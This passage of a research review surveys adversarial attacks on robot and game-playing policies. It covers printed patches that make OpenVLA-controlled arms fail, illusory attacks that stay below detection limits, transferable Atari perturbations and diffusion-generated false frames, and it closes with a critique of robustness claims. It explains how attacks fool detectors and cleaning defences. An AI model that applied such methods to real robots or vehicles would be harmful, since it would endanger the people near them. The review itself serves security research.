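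### Robots that follow written instructions

Since 2025, much of the work has been on vision-language-action models. These models take a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and output the robot's movements. The most common target is OpenVLA, an openly available model trained on recorded demonstrations, so these are attacks on policies trained by imitation. Most tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects in four sets of ten tasks.

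In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Xu, Koh and colleagues introduced a patch attack called EDPA that doesn't depend on the type of robot or on how the model represents actions. The patch changes the model's internal representation of the image as much as possible and weakens the match between that representation and the instruction. On the LIBERO benchmark, the patches made several models fail much more often.

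Failure rates in this literature include attempts that would have failed without an attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of LIBERO attempts without a patch and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary picture in view. If 45 per cent of attempts fail under an attack, the failure rate is therefore only 5.5 percentage points higher than with an ordinary picture.

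Their own attack, DURA, made every task attempt fail when the attacker had the model's weights. When the attacker could only submit images and instructions and read the resulting movements, 86 per cent of attempts failed, and each patch took about 205,000 queries. In tests with the weights, a patch covering 1 per cent of the image had little effect, but 77 per cent of attempts failed at 2 per cent coverage and 99 per cent at 5 per cent.

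DURA uses a diffusion model to generate a patch that looks like an ordinary picture, but the policies it attacks are not diffusion policies. Diffusion policies are difficult to attack because computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, and because the same image can lead to different movements depending on the random starting noise.

### Printed patches in front of real robot arms

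Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the clearest measurement on hardware in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it in the workspace of an industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
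|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

The drop of 60 percentage points on the first task is more than seven times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Wang and colleagues don't report a trial with an unoptimised printed picture, which would have shown how much of the drop came from an unfamiliar object in view. Han and colleagues' ordinary picture caused a drop of 16 points in simulation, so the optimised pattern probably accounts for most of the 60-point drop.

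The attacker sees only the beginning of a task, up to 40 frames in the simulated tests, and has to compute a patch that still works later in the task. The method places the patch where the model's attention is strongest, then optimises the pattern to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to change the arm's path. This requires access to the model's internals, a setting Wang and colleagues call grey-box.

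With 30 frames, 81 per cent of simulated attempts failed. With ten, 59 per cent failed, and in one set of tasks only 33 per cent did. Compressing the images as JPEGs or blurring them barely changed the results, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on details that an ordinary camera would lose.

The effect was at least as large on the real arm as in simulation. In LIBERO, the patch reduced the success rate to 19 per cent. If Han and colleagues' 76.5 per cent is taken as the normal rate, the patch eliminated about 75 per cent of successes. On the arm, it eliminated 83 per cent in one task and 86 per cent in the other. However, the setup favoured the attacker. The camera was fixed overhead and a rigid support kept the patch facing it, so the pattern did not have to work across large changes of angle or distance.

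Han and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they placed the patch in the camera's view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This shows that the patch caused the stops, but Han and colleagues give no success rate over repeated trials.

### Transfer between models

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tests whether a patch computed on one vision-language-action model works on another. Suppose the two models' image representations are related by a roughly linear map $A$. If the patch changes the first model's representation by $\Delta z$ and the second's by $\Delta g$, then

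$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert_2-\varepsilon ,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which the map can scale a change and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear approximation. A large enough change in the first model must then also disturb the second. If the models represent images very differently, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ may be close to zero or $\varepsilon$ may be large, and the bound guarantees nothing.

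The attack optimises the patch over random positions and angles. The victim models were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on OpenVLA but is trained differently. The table gives task success in LIBERO.

| Patch computed on | Victim | No patch | Strongest earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA tuned on LIBERO | One model for all tasks | 98% | 41% | 6% |
| OpenVLA trained on real recordings | One model for all tasks | 98% | 65% | 40% |
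| OpenVLA tuned on LIBERO | Separate model for each set | 97% | 61% | 44% |
| OpenVLA trained on real recordings | Separate model for each set | 97% | 85% | 62% |

*When Robots Obey the Patch* labels the results for the model trained on real recordings "physical", and Han and colleagues use the word in the same way. It refers to the training data of the model used to compute the patch. All these tests took place in the simulator, so the difference between 6 and 40 per cent shows the effect of using a less similar model, not of printing the patch.

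Transfer to a different family of models seems much weaker. Han and colleagues tested the same attack on $\pi_0$-FAST, which is not based on OpenVLA. The failure rate was 26 per cent, compared with 21 per cent with an ordinary picture and 14.5 per cent with no picture. The attack was a competitor to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its developers would have. Even so, an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model controls a robot probably can't rely on a patch made for OpenVLA.

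### After the patch is gone

Removing a patch doesn't undo the movements it caused. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a robot can still finish its task once the patch is gone. In LIBERO, they added an EDPA patch covering 5 per cent of each image from both of the robot's cameras and removed it at different times. They then let OpenVLA-OFT continue from the resulting state with clean images.

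For comparison, they put the robot into other states with an unoptimised patch, or with random errors as large as those the attack had caused. The random errors either changed direction each time or kept the same direction throughout. The table shows how many attempts at the longer tasks still succeeded, with time counted from when the patch clearly began to affect the robot's actions. Without disturbance, all attempts succeeded.

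| Time until removal | EDPA patch | Unoptimised patch | Random errors, changing direction | Random errors, fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2.0 s | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

After two seconds, nearly two thirds of the attacked attempts were beyond recovery, compared with about an eighth of attempts with errors of the same size in a fixed direction. The patch therefore causes errors that are especially hard to correct, much as an FGSM perturbation does more damage than noise of the same size.

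A detector would have to detect the attack very quickly to help. Wu and colleagues trained a modified version of the model on states that the attack had caused. Switching to this version 0.4 seconds after the attack began to work, with the patch still in view, raised the success rate from 7.7 to 47.4 per cent. Switching later helped much less.

### Hardware tests and systems in use

There is little evidence from hardware, and most of it comes from imitation-trained robots. Of the studies here, only Wang and colleagues' measured a printed pattern's effect repeatedly, in 100 attacked trials covering two tasks on one arm. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the painted lines, the roadside pattern and the sensor interference were tested only in simulation. The demonstration-guided attack drove a real wheeled robot off its track, but it did so by changing numbers inside the robot's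 software.

None of these driving studies used a real car on a road, and none of the studies reports an attack on a robot or vehicle in everyday use, but they are laboratory experiments that weren't designed to collect such incidents. The closest example is earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues, in which researchers interfered with the radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras of a Tesla Model S without touching the car. It shows that an outsider can disturb a production vehicle's sensors, but not that an outsider can use them to control a learned policy.

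## From 2021: false observations that stay plausible

Researchers usually limited how much an attacker could change the observation at each step, assuming that small changes are hard to notice. But the victim never receives the true observation, so it can't measure the change and can only check whether its observations are consistent with one another. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and reports its position every 0.02 seconds, so successive readings should be 20 centimetres apart. An attacker who shifts the readings by 5 centimetres, alternately forwards and backwards, makes the car's speed appear to jump between 5 and 15 metres per second, which no car can do. Adding 50 metres to every reading is a change a thousand times as large, but it leaves the apparent speed correct.

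### Detectability as a limit

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limit how far an attack changes the whole sequence of observations and actions. Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of a sequence $\tau$ in normal operation and $P_\nu(\tau)$ its probability under the attack $\nu$. The attacker solves

$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\nu)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{P_\nu(\tau)}\ \le\ \kappa .$$

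The limit $\kappa$ restricts every possible detector. If a detector raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ and misses an attack with probability $\beta$, then

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\ \le\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\nu).$$

For a divergence of 0.1 per episode and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, no detector can catch more than about 17 per cent of attacked episodes. But divergences add up over independent episodes, so a small positive $\kappa$ hides an attacker only for a while. If a detector judges ten episodes together, the divergence is 1.0 and the bound rises to about 69 per cent.

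With $\kappa=0$, the two distributions match, so no amount of data helps detect the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack. It still does harm because the attacker can break the link between the true state and the reported state without changing how often each sequence of reports occurs.

Their one-step example starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim sees the state and picks one of two actions, and then the episode ends. Their published averages are consistent with rewards of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2, and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the victim earns $\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=1$ on average.

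An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but the victim then sees "state 1" in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, and would notice after a few dozen. The perfect attacker always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2, so "state 1" appears with probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$, the same as without an attack. The victim acts correctly only when the attacker truthfully reports state 2, which happens in a third of episodes, so it earns $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16$.

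### Tests with a detector and with people

On simulated control tasks, the perfect attacker uses a simulator. It first reports the mirror image of the true starting position, which is equally likely in these tasks. At each later step, it feeds the victim's action into the simulator and reports the resulting observation. The victim receives the observations of a genuine episode, but they come from the simulated robot rather than the one it is moving. This attack needs neither training nor the victim's weights.

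Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers with reinforcement learning for a positive $\kappa$. The divergence is too hard to compute exactly, so they penalised the squared difference between each false observation and the simulator's prediction from the previous false observation and the victim's action. They raised the penalty's weight whenever the attacker exceeded the limit and lowered it otherwise.

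The victim had a detector trained on normal episodes. The detector adds up signs of unusual motion and raises a false alarm in about 3 per cent of normal episodes. Each cell below gives the average return and then the share of episodes the detector flagged. The SA-RL and trained illusory attackers had a budget of 0.2 on rescaled observations, and the perfect attacker had a budget of 1.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Trained illusory | Perfect illusory |
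|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 4% | −1,205 / 3% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 4% | 30 / 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 3% |
| Hopper | 958 / 3% | −762 / 96% | −261 / 2% | 679 / 3% |

The trained illusory attack did at least about two thirds as much damage as SA-RL while raising almost no alarms. The perfect attack was weak on Hopper, perhaps because Hopper's mirrored starting position differs little from the true one. The conventional attacks were detectable even with small budgets. In CartPole, a gradient attack with a budget of 0.05 lowered the return only from 500 to 485, yet the detector flagged 87 per cent of its episodes.

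Detection rates were low partly because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the attacker's limit to this detector's sensitivity on each task. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged attacked episodes less often than normal ones. A test that also checks for suspiciously regular motion might catch the attacked episodes.

Ten graduate students then watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They answered "no" for 34 per cent of the unattacked clips, 81 per cent of those under SA-RL and 32 per cent of those under the illusory attack. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest difference between the illusory and unattacked clips, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long.

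### Directions that different games share

Illusory attacks depend on the dynamics of one task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Ezgi Korkmaz (2021) found perturbations that depend on the task much less. Korkmaz computed a perturbation for one randomly chosen Atari screen and added it to every screen of another episode, or of another game. Random noise of the same size as these perturbations is harmless.

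The table shows what percentage of the possible loss in score each perturbation caused, where 100 per cent is the loss from always choosing the worst action. The first three rows use an elastic-net attack, which penalises both the 1-norm and 2-norm of the change and so concentrates it on fewer pixels.

| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
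| New for each screen | 65% | 82% | 10% | 75% | 82% | 100% |
| Fixed, from the same game | 76% | 96% | 61% | 98% | 52% | 100% |
| Fixed, from a different game | 50% | 82% | 91% | 99% | 31% | 95% |
| Fixed, from a different game, Carlini-Wagner | 2% | 92% | 30% | 4% | 2% | 97% |
| Gaussian noise | 8% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

In JamesBond, a fixed perturbation did more harm than a new one for each screen. It kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, whereas the changing perturbations caused a different wrong action each time.

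Korkmaz concludes that the games contain fragile features that agents learn to rely on, whatever the training method. Perturbations computed on ordinary agents also worked on SA-DQN agents, causing 40 to 100 per cent of the possible loss when they came from the same game and 24 to 66 per cent when they came from a different one. The evidence that games share these features is uneven, because with the Carlini-Wagner attack the effect nearly vanished in three of the six games. The Gaussian noise control is also too weak, because the noise is spread thinly over the screen while an elastic-net perturbation changes fewer pixels by larger amounts. Shuffling the perturbation's pixels would have shown whether its pattern matters or only its concentration.

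### Robust training and low frequencies

Robust training may move a policy's weak spots instead of removing them. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, computed the smallest perturbations that change an agent's action and broke them down with a Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the screen, such as a general brightening, and high frequencies are differences between neighbouring pixels. If $F(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$ along the two sides of the image, the energy at frequency $f$ is

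$$E(f)=\sum_{\max(u,v)=f}|F(u,v)|^2 .$$

In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for SA-DQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for ordinary agents. A second test zeroed one pixel at a time and measured how much value the agent expected to lose through the resulting choice of action. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive in a part of the screen that its character can't reach, while the SA-DQN agent was most sensitive along a single column elsewhere.

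This suggests that robustly trained agents should cope badly with smooth changes to the whole image. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested such changes, along with some that mainly affect fine detail. None requires knowledge of the policy. The Pong tests, for example, rotated the screen by 3 degrees or shifted it two pixels along one axis and one along the other. The table again gives the share of the possible loss. RADIAL is the training method of Oikarinen and colleagues.

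| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 88% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression artefacts | 98% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 98% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving the image | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

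Robust training gave almost no protection here, except that blur hardly affected SA-DQN in BankHeist. Korkmaz also claims that robustly trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. The table can't show this, because nearly every agent failed completely. Tests that varied the strength of each change give better evidence. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the robustly trained agents fail almost completely but barely affected ordinary ones. This fits the Fourier result, because a constant has the lowest possible frequency.

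A later test by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave mixed results. In Pong, a change of brightness and contrast cut an ordinary DQN agent's return to −21 but left an SA-DQN agent with 11. In Freeway, SA-DQN had a higher return than DQN under blur (27 against 18) but a lower one under a one-degree rotation (21 against 27). The researchers also consider the larger rotations and movements easy for a person to see.

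### Realistic frames with a different meaning

A rotated Pong screen still shows the ball in the same place relative to the paddle. Sun, Liu and colleagues wanted false images that change what the agent should do. In their driving example, a pedestrian disappears from a crossing and the car fails to brake. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model trained on normal episodes to generate the next screen from the last four screens and actions. The model starts from random noise and removes it in five steps. In simplified form, each step makes three changes to the unfinished image $x$:

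$$x\leftarrow x-\Gamma\,\nabla_x Q\big(s_t,\pi(x)\big),\qquad x\leftarrow\operatorname{denoise}(x,\text{history}),\qquad x\leftarrow x-\nabla_x\lVert x-\mathrm{AE}(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The first change uses the MinQ objective, with strength $\Gamma$, to steer the image towards one that causes an action that is harmful in the true state. The second makes the image fit the history. The third uses an autoencoder, $\mathrm{AE}$, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. It was trained only on normal screens and rebuilds unrealistic ones badly, so the attacker adjusts the image to reduce this error.

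The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true history, so the false frame stays close to the real scene, but an object may vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames that the victim has already seen, so it can keep the false scene consistent over time. For example, it can show a car that has already passed the crossing while the real car is still approaching it. SHIFT-I is close to an illusory attack on images, which Franzmeyer and colleagues' own method can't handle.

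The table gives average returns over ten runs with an attack at every step. CAR-DQN, Li and colleagues' method, reduces the largest error in the Q-values. DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to clean the observation before the agent acts.

| Victim | Pong: SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | Freeway: SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | AirSim driving: SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (no attack: 21, 34 and 40) | −21 | −21 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
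| SA-DQN | −21 | −21 | 19 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| CAR-DQN | −21 | −21 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| DP-DQN | −21 | −21 | 22 | 11 | 19 | 5 |
| DMBP | −14 | −21 | 22 | 19 | 21 | 6 |

Sun, Liu and colleagues write that the attack lowers returns by more than half. That is true in most cases, but DMBP kept 22 of the 34 points in Freeway under SHIFT-O. The earlier attacks, PGD and PA-AD, did much less damage to DP-DQN in Freeway, leaving returns of about 29 even at 15 brightness steps.

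The attacker needs the victim's weights, its Q-values and the true state. Generating each image takes about 0.2 seconds, three times as long as an Atari agent has to make a decision. Another version attacks only a quarter of the steps. In SHIFT-I, the attacker steers only those frames towards harm but still has to generate all the others to keep the sequence consistent.

The evidence that SHIFT is stealthy is weaker than the evidence that it does damage. Its images had the lowest autoencoder error of the attacks compared, but the attack minimises that error. Two detectors that compare successive frames missed both versions of SHIFT, but they also missed rotated screens. A third detector, designed to recognise diffusion-generated images, flagged over 95 per cent of ordinary generated screens but under 5 per cent of SHIFT's. The detector's training data did not include SHIFT's images, and a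 defender could presumably add some.

### Why cleaning the image doesn't help

DP-DQN and DMBP work roughly by replacing the observation with a similar screen that could occur in normal play. Against small perturbations, that screen is usually the true one. Suppose that moving the Pong ball changes eight pixels by half the brightness range. The squared distance between the old and new screens is then $8\times0.5^2=2$. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the true screen $s$, the squared distance to the screen $s'$ with the moved ball exceeds the squared distance to $s$ by

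$$\lVert s-s'\rVert_2^2+2\,\delta^\top(s-s')\ \ge\ 2-2\times8\times\tfrac{15}{255}\times0.5\approx1.5 .$$

Even with a change of 15 brightness steps per pixel, the true screen is still the closer match. SHIFT instead produces a screen that already looks like normal play but has the ball elsewhere. The cleaning model therefore changes little and leaves the ball where the attacker put it.

Under the 2-norm, the moved ball is a smaller change than the noise, with a length of about 1.4 compared with 4.9 for noise of 15 steps on all 7,056 pixels. Yet the infinity norm rules out the moved ball and allows the noise. Huang and colleagues had already used a false ball to change the meaning of a screen under a 1-norm budget in 2017, so this kind of attack later received less attention partly because subsequent work settled on the infinity norm.

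### What limit makes the question meaningful

One reply is that an attacker who can change an image without limit would mislead any agent. If a car's camera falsely shows an empty road, driving on is the right response to that image, so the resulting crash doesn't reveal a fault in the network.

One answer is to allow only false observations that leave the best action unchanged, as Li and colleagues do, so that any loss comes from errors in the trained policy. Blur, small rotations and faint noise mostly meet this limit, but removing a pedestrian or mirroring a pendulum does not. Attacks that change the best action test how well the whole system can check its inputs, and a limit on detectability suits them better. Such a limit sets a number the attacker must stay below, which SHIFT lacks. Sun, Liu and colleagues define thresholds for realism and for closeness to the true scene, but their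 attack only approximates them, and they set $\Gamma$ anywhere from 0.5 to 6 depending on the task and the defence.

In the one-step example, an agent that ignores its observations and always takes the action that suits state 1 earns 2/3, whatever the attacker reports. No agent can guarantee more, because an attacker can send random reports with the normal frequencies. The fall from 1 to 1/6 therefore includes an unavoidable loss of 1/3, and the remaining 1/2 comes from trusting the reports. However, the agent that ignores its observations also earns only 2/3, instead of 1, when nobody is attacking.

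An attack can also be limited by which inputs the attacker controls. A perfect illusory attack defeats any software that reads only the falsified observations, so Franzmeyer and colleagues call for protection in the hardware and the wider system. They also assume that the victim can't see its rewards during operation, since falling rewards could reveal the attack. SHIFT-I's false observations stop being plausible if the agent receives even one true observation. A car with a second sensor that the attacker can't alter could compare the two sensors' readings, but it would have to do so before reaching the crossing.

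## Are policies more fragile than classifiers?

When Huang and colleagues first attacked trained policies in 2017, they thought that some training algorithms might produce resistant ones. By 2021, Sun and colleagues had concluded that common policies can be much more vulnerable to small perturbations than image classifiers, and noted that few papers had compared the two. Researchers can measure how small a change flips a single decision in the same way for a policy and a classifier. But the two differ by nature in how much harm a flipped decision does, because a policy's wrong action can change what it observes next, while a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

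### One policy against one classifier

Sun and colleagues attacked a well-trained DQN for Pong and a classifier of similar architecture trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each input, they picked a random target other than the network's original answer and ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.005, slightly more than one brightness step. The attack succeeded every time on the DQN and 15 per cent of the time on the classifier.

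The classifier's result is plausible. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked another small CIFAR-10 classifier, with an accuracy of 91 per cent, in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. PGD lowered its accuracy to 73 per cent at two brightness steps, 48 per cent at four and 0.3 per cent at 16. Their attacker only needed to cause any wrong label, which is easier than causing a chosen one. Ordinary DQN agents lose almost all their return at a single brightness step.

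Still, the direct test covers only one pair of networks, and their inputs differ in size. A Pong input normally has 28,224 values, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. In the linear account, with weights of equal size, the same perturbation budget moves a Pong score about nine times as far as a CIFAR-10 score. If the weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, the factor is about three. Part of the gap may therefore come from input size rather than the kind of training.

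The 100 per cent success rate is also a poor measure of how much more fragile the DQN is, because PA-AD had already made a Pong DQN lose every point at a budget of 0.0002. Testing both networks at a range of budgets would have shown how many times more fragile the DQN is. Some of the successful attacks would also have been harmless. If Pong's six actions form three pairs, and the two actions in each pair have the same effect, one in five randomly chosen target actions leaves the paddle's movement unchanged.

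### Small margins between actions

Sun and colleagues' main explanation concerns the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. A classifier trains on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the correct label's score rises further above the others. If the correct label leads each of nine rivals by $g$, the loss is $\log(1+9e^{-g})$, which is 1.46 for a lead of 1 and 0.06 for a lead of 5. DQN training instead rewards accurate value estimates. If two actions are worth 10.00 and 9.96, a network that widens the gap between its estimates to 1 becomes less accurate, so training narrows it again.

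The best action's Q-value can be only slightly higher than the second best. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average gap of about 0.04 in Seaquest, where the average state value was about 15. According to the paper, a little noise in training updates can therefore reorder the actions.

A small gap isn't enough to make a decision fragile, however. If the scores are roughly linear near the input $s$, the smallest change per pixel that closes the gap between the two best actions is

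$$\epsilon_{\min}\approx\frac{Q_1(s)-Q_2(s)}{\lVert\nabla_s(Q_1-Q_2)\rVert_1}.$$

Multiplying all the Q-values by ten leaves $\epsilon_{\min}$ unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold. For the same reason, a classifier that widens its margins just by scaling up its scores gains no protection. A perturbation that raises all the Q-values equally doesn't change which action ranks highest. The gap of 0.04 therefore matters only relative to how sensitive the difference between the two Q-values is to the pixels. Sun and colleagues didn't measure this sensitivity and assume that it is about the same for both networks.

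Training can widen the gaps without changing which action is best. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modifies the Q-value update rule in this way to make the choice of action less sensitive to errors in the learned values. Agents trained with the modified rule performed considerably better. Attacking such agents would directly test the margin explanation.

The explanation fits DQN best, and DQN agents were also the most vulnerable in the early Atari experiments. Actor-critic methods such as PPO adjust the action probabilities directly and can make one action almost certain. But they usually reward the policy for spreading probability across actions, to encourage exploration, and this discourages wide margins.

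Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of both policy-gradient and DQN policies to training that reduces the average error but not the largest error. This may well be correct, but it can't explain a difference in fragility between policies and classifiers, because ordinary classifier training also minimises an average loss.

### The size of the network

Sun and colleagues also point to network size. The usual DQN has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, while image classifiers can have a hundred layers. Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks can be more robust even without robust training. The difference in size may help explain why policies look fragile next to the large classifiers in the literature, but it can't explain the result of 100 against 15 per cent, because the two networks in that test had similar designs.

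Zou and colleagues' results seem to show that larger networks are more robust, but two of the results suggest that PGD worked badly on the larger networks, so their accuracy under attack overstates their robustness. Under a strong PGD attack, the ordinary six-layer classifier kept 5 per cent accuracy and the 18-layer ResNet-18 kept 46 per cent. However, a ResNet-18 trained on attacked images, which should have made it more robust, kept only 28 per cent. A pretrained version of the six-layer network kept 68 per cent accuracy when the perturbations were computed on the network itself, but only 58 per cent when they were computed on a different network.

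### A map of one screen

The fragmentation in Kos and Song's map of an A3C agent's decisions in Pong may not indicate fragility, because the map shows only the most common of seven sampled actions at each point. If the agent chose "up" with a probability of 55 per cent and "down" with 45 per cent throughout a region, "down" would be the most common sample at about 39 per cent of the points. The region would look speckled even though the policy was constant there. Plotting the probabilities would have avoided this problem.

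Kos and Song also mapped agents that they had retrained with random noise or FGSM perturbations. These agents withstood FGSM better, even at larger budgets than those used in retraining, but their maps looked more fragmented than the original agent's. Retraining may have fragmented the maps by making the agents less certain of their choices. The number of patches did not reliably indicate how well an agent played under attack. There is also no matching map of a classifier, so these maps can't show whether policies are more fragile than classifiers.

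### Classifiers trained by policy gradient

Zou and colleagues kept the images and the network fixed and changed only how the classifier learned. They treated each photograph as a one-step task in which the network's action is a label and the reward is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. For an image $X$ with the correct label $y$, each training step samples a label $a$ and uses the loss

$$-\mathbb{1}(a=y)\,\log\pi(a\mid X),$$

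where $\mathbb{1}(a=y)$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Half the time the label is chosen uniformly at random, to encourage exploration.

The table gives the accuracy of their six-layer networks on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that adapt their step size and use several objectives. Square Attack changes random squares of the image and doesn't use gradients. The attacks in the middle three rows evidently had smaller budgets than PGD, so the fair comparison is within each row.

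| Attack | Ordinary training | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, 2-norm budget of 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| AutoAttack, cross-entropy objective | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| AutoAttack, targeted | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD perturbations computed on the ordinary classifier | 5.8% | 8.3% |

When attacked with PGD, a classifier trained with policy gradients appears far more robust than an ordinary one, but the difference nearly disappears under all the other attacks. PGD fails to find the harmful perturbations on the policy-gradient network, but they still exist, and an attacker can find them on an ordinary classifier and transfer them.

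### Gradients that hide a weakness

Researchers call this gradient masking. The network seems robust because its gradients don't lead the attacker to the perturbations that would fool it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. To compute useful gradients, they replaced operations that lacked one with a smooth approximation, and averaged over many random draws when a defence used randomness.

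They also treat it as a warning sign when attacks without access to the network beat attacks with access, or when an attacker with a very large budget does not always succeed. Zou and colleagues' network shows both signs. At the same budget, its accuracy was 8 per cent under transferred perturbations and 56 per cent under direct PGD. That budget lets every colour value change by up to 32 brightness steps, yet PGD still failed on more than half of the images.

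The failure is clear in the measurements with different norms. A change of at most $\epsilon$ in each of 3,072 values has a 2-norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx55\epsilon$. An infinity-norm attack of 16 brightness steps therefore stays within a 2-norm budget of 3.5, so each successful attack also counts against the network at that budget.

| 2-norm budget | Ordinary, 2-norm PGD | Policy gradient, 2-norm PGD | Infinity-norm budget that fits inside | Ordinary, infinity-norm PGD | Policy gradient, infinity-norm PGD |
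|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25.4% | 70.1% | 4/255 | 47.9% | 49.3% |
| 2.0 | 17.6% | 69.1% | 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| 3.5 | 14.3% | 65.5% | 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% |

At a budget of 3.5, the policy-gradient classifier's true accuracy is therefore at most 4.2 per cent, although the estimate from 2-norm PGD is 65.5 per cent. Zou and colleagues traced PGD's failure to the direction of the gradient. Successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions on the ordinary classifier, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but on the policy-gradient classifier the similarity was low or negative, at about −0.2. With a step length of 0.3, an attacker who always moves in the same direction covers a distance of 7 in 24 steps. One who moves in random directions is typically only $0.3\sqrt{250}\approx4.7$ from the start after all 250 steps, and closer if successive steps partly cancel.

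Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in ordinary classifiers trained on voting data. These networks were often so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, which left PGD with no direction to follow. A policy that is almost certain of its action could defeat a gradient attack in the same way. The A3C agent that won every point in Pong under PGD may be robust, but it should also be tested with attacks that don't rely on its gradients.

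### Whether reinforcement learning is to blame

Zou and colleagues' experiment does not support the claim that reinforcement learning itself makes networks fragile. With the same images and architecture, the policy-gradient classifier was about as vulnerable as the ordinary one once the attacks worked properly.

This is a narrow test, though, because the training amounts to ordinary classifier training that skips some images at random. The loss above equals the cross-entropy loss when the sampled label is correct and is zero when it is wrong. There are no Q-values or later rewards, and the network's outputs don't affect which images it sees next. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected fragility that comes from learning Q-values or from an agent gathering its own data.

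The policy-gradient classifier also trained for much longer, making 2,000 passes through the data while the ordinary classifier made 100. The longer training might explain the paper's most promising result. When the training of both classifiers included attacked images, the policy-gradient version kept 32 per cent accuracy under Square Attack and the ordinary version kept 20 per cent. Gradient masking can't easily explain this difference, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients.

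### What a flipped decision costs

A classifier that mislabels 1 per cent of 200 photographs still gets 198 right. Suppose instead that a policy has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error at each of 200 steps, independently of the others. It survives with a probability of

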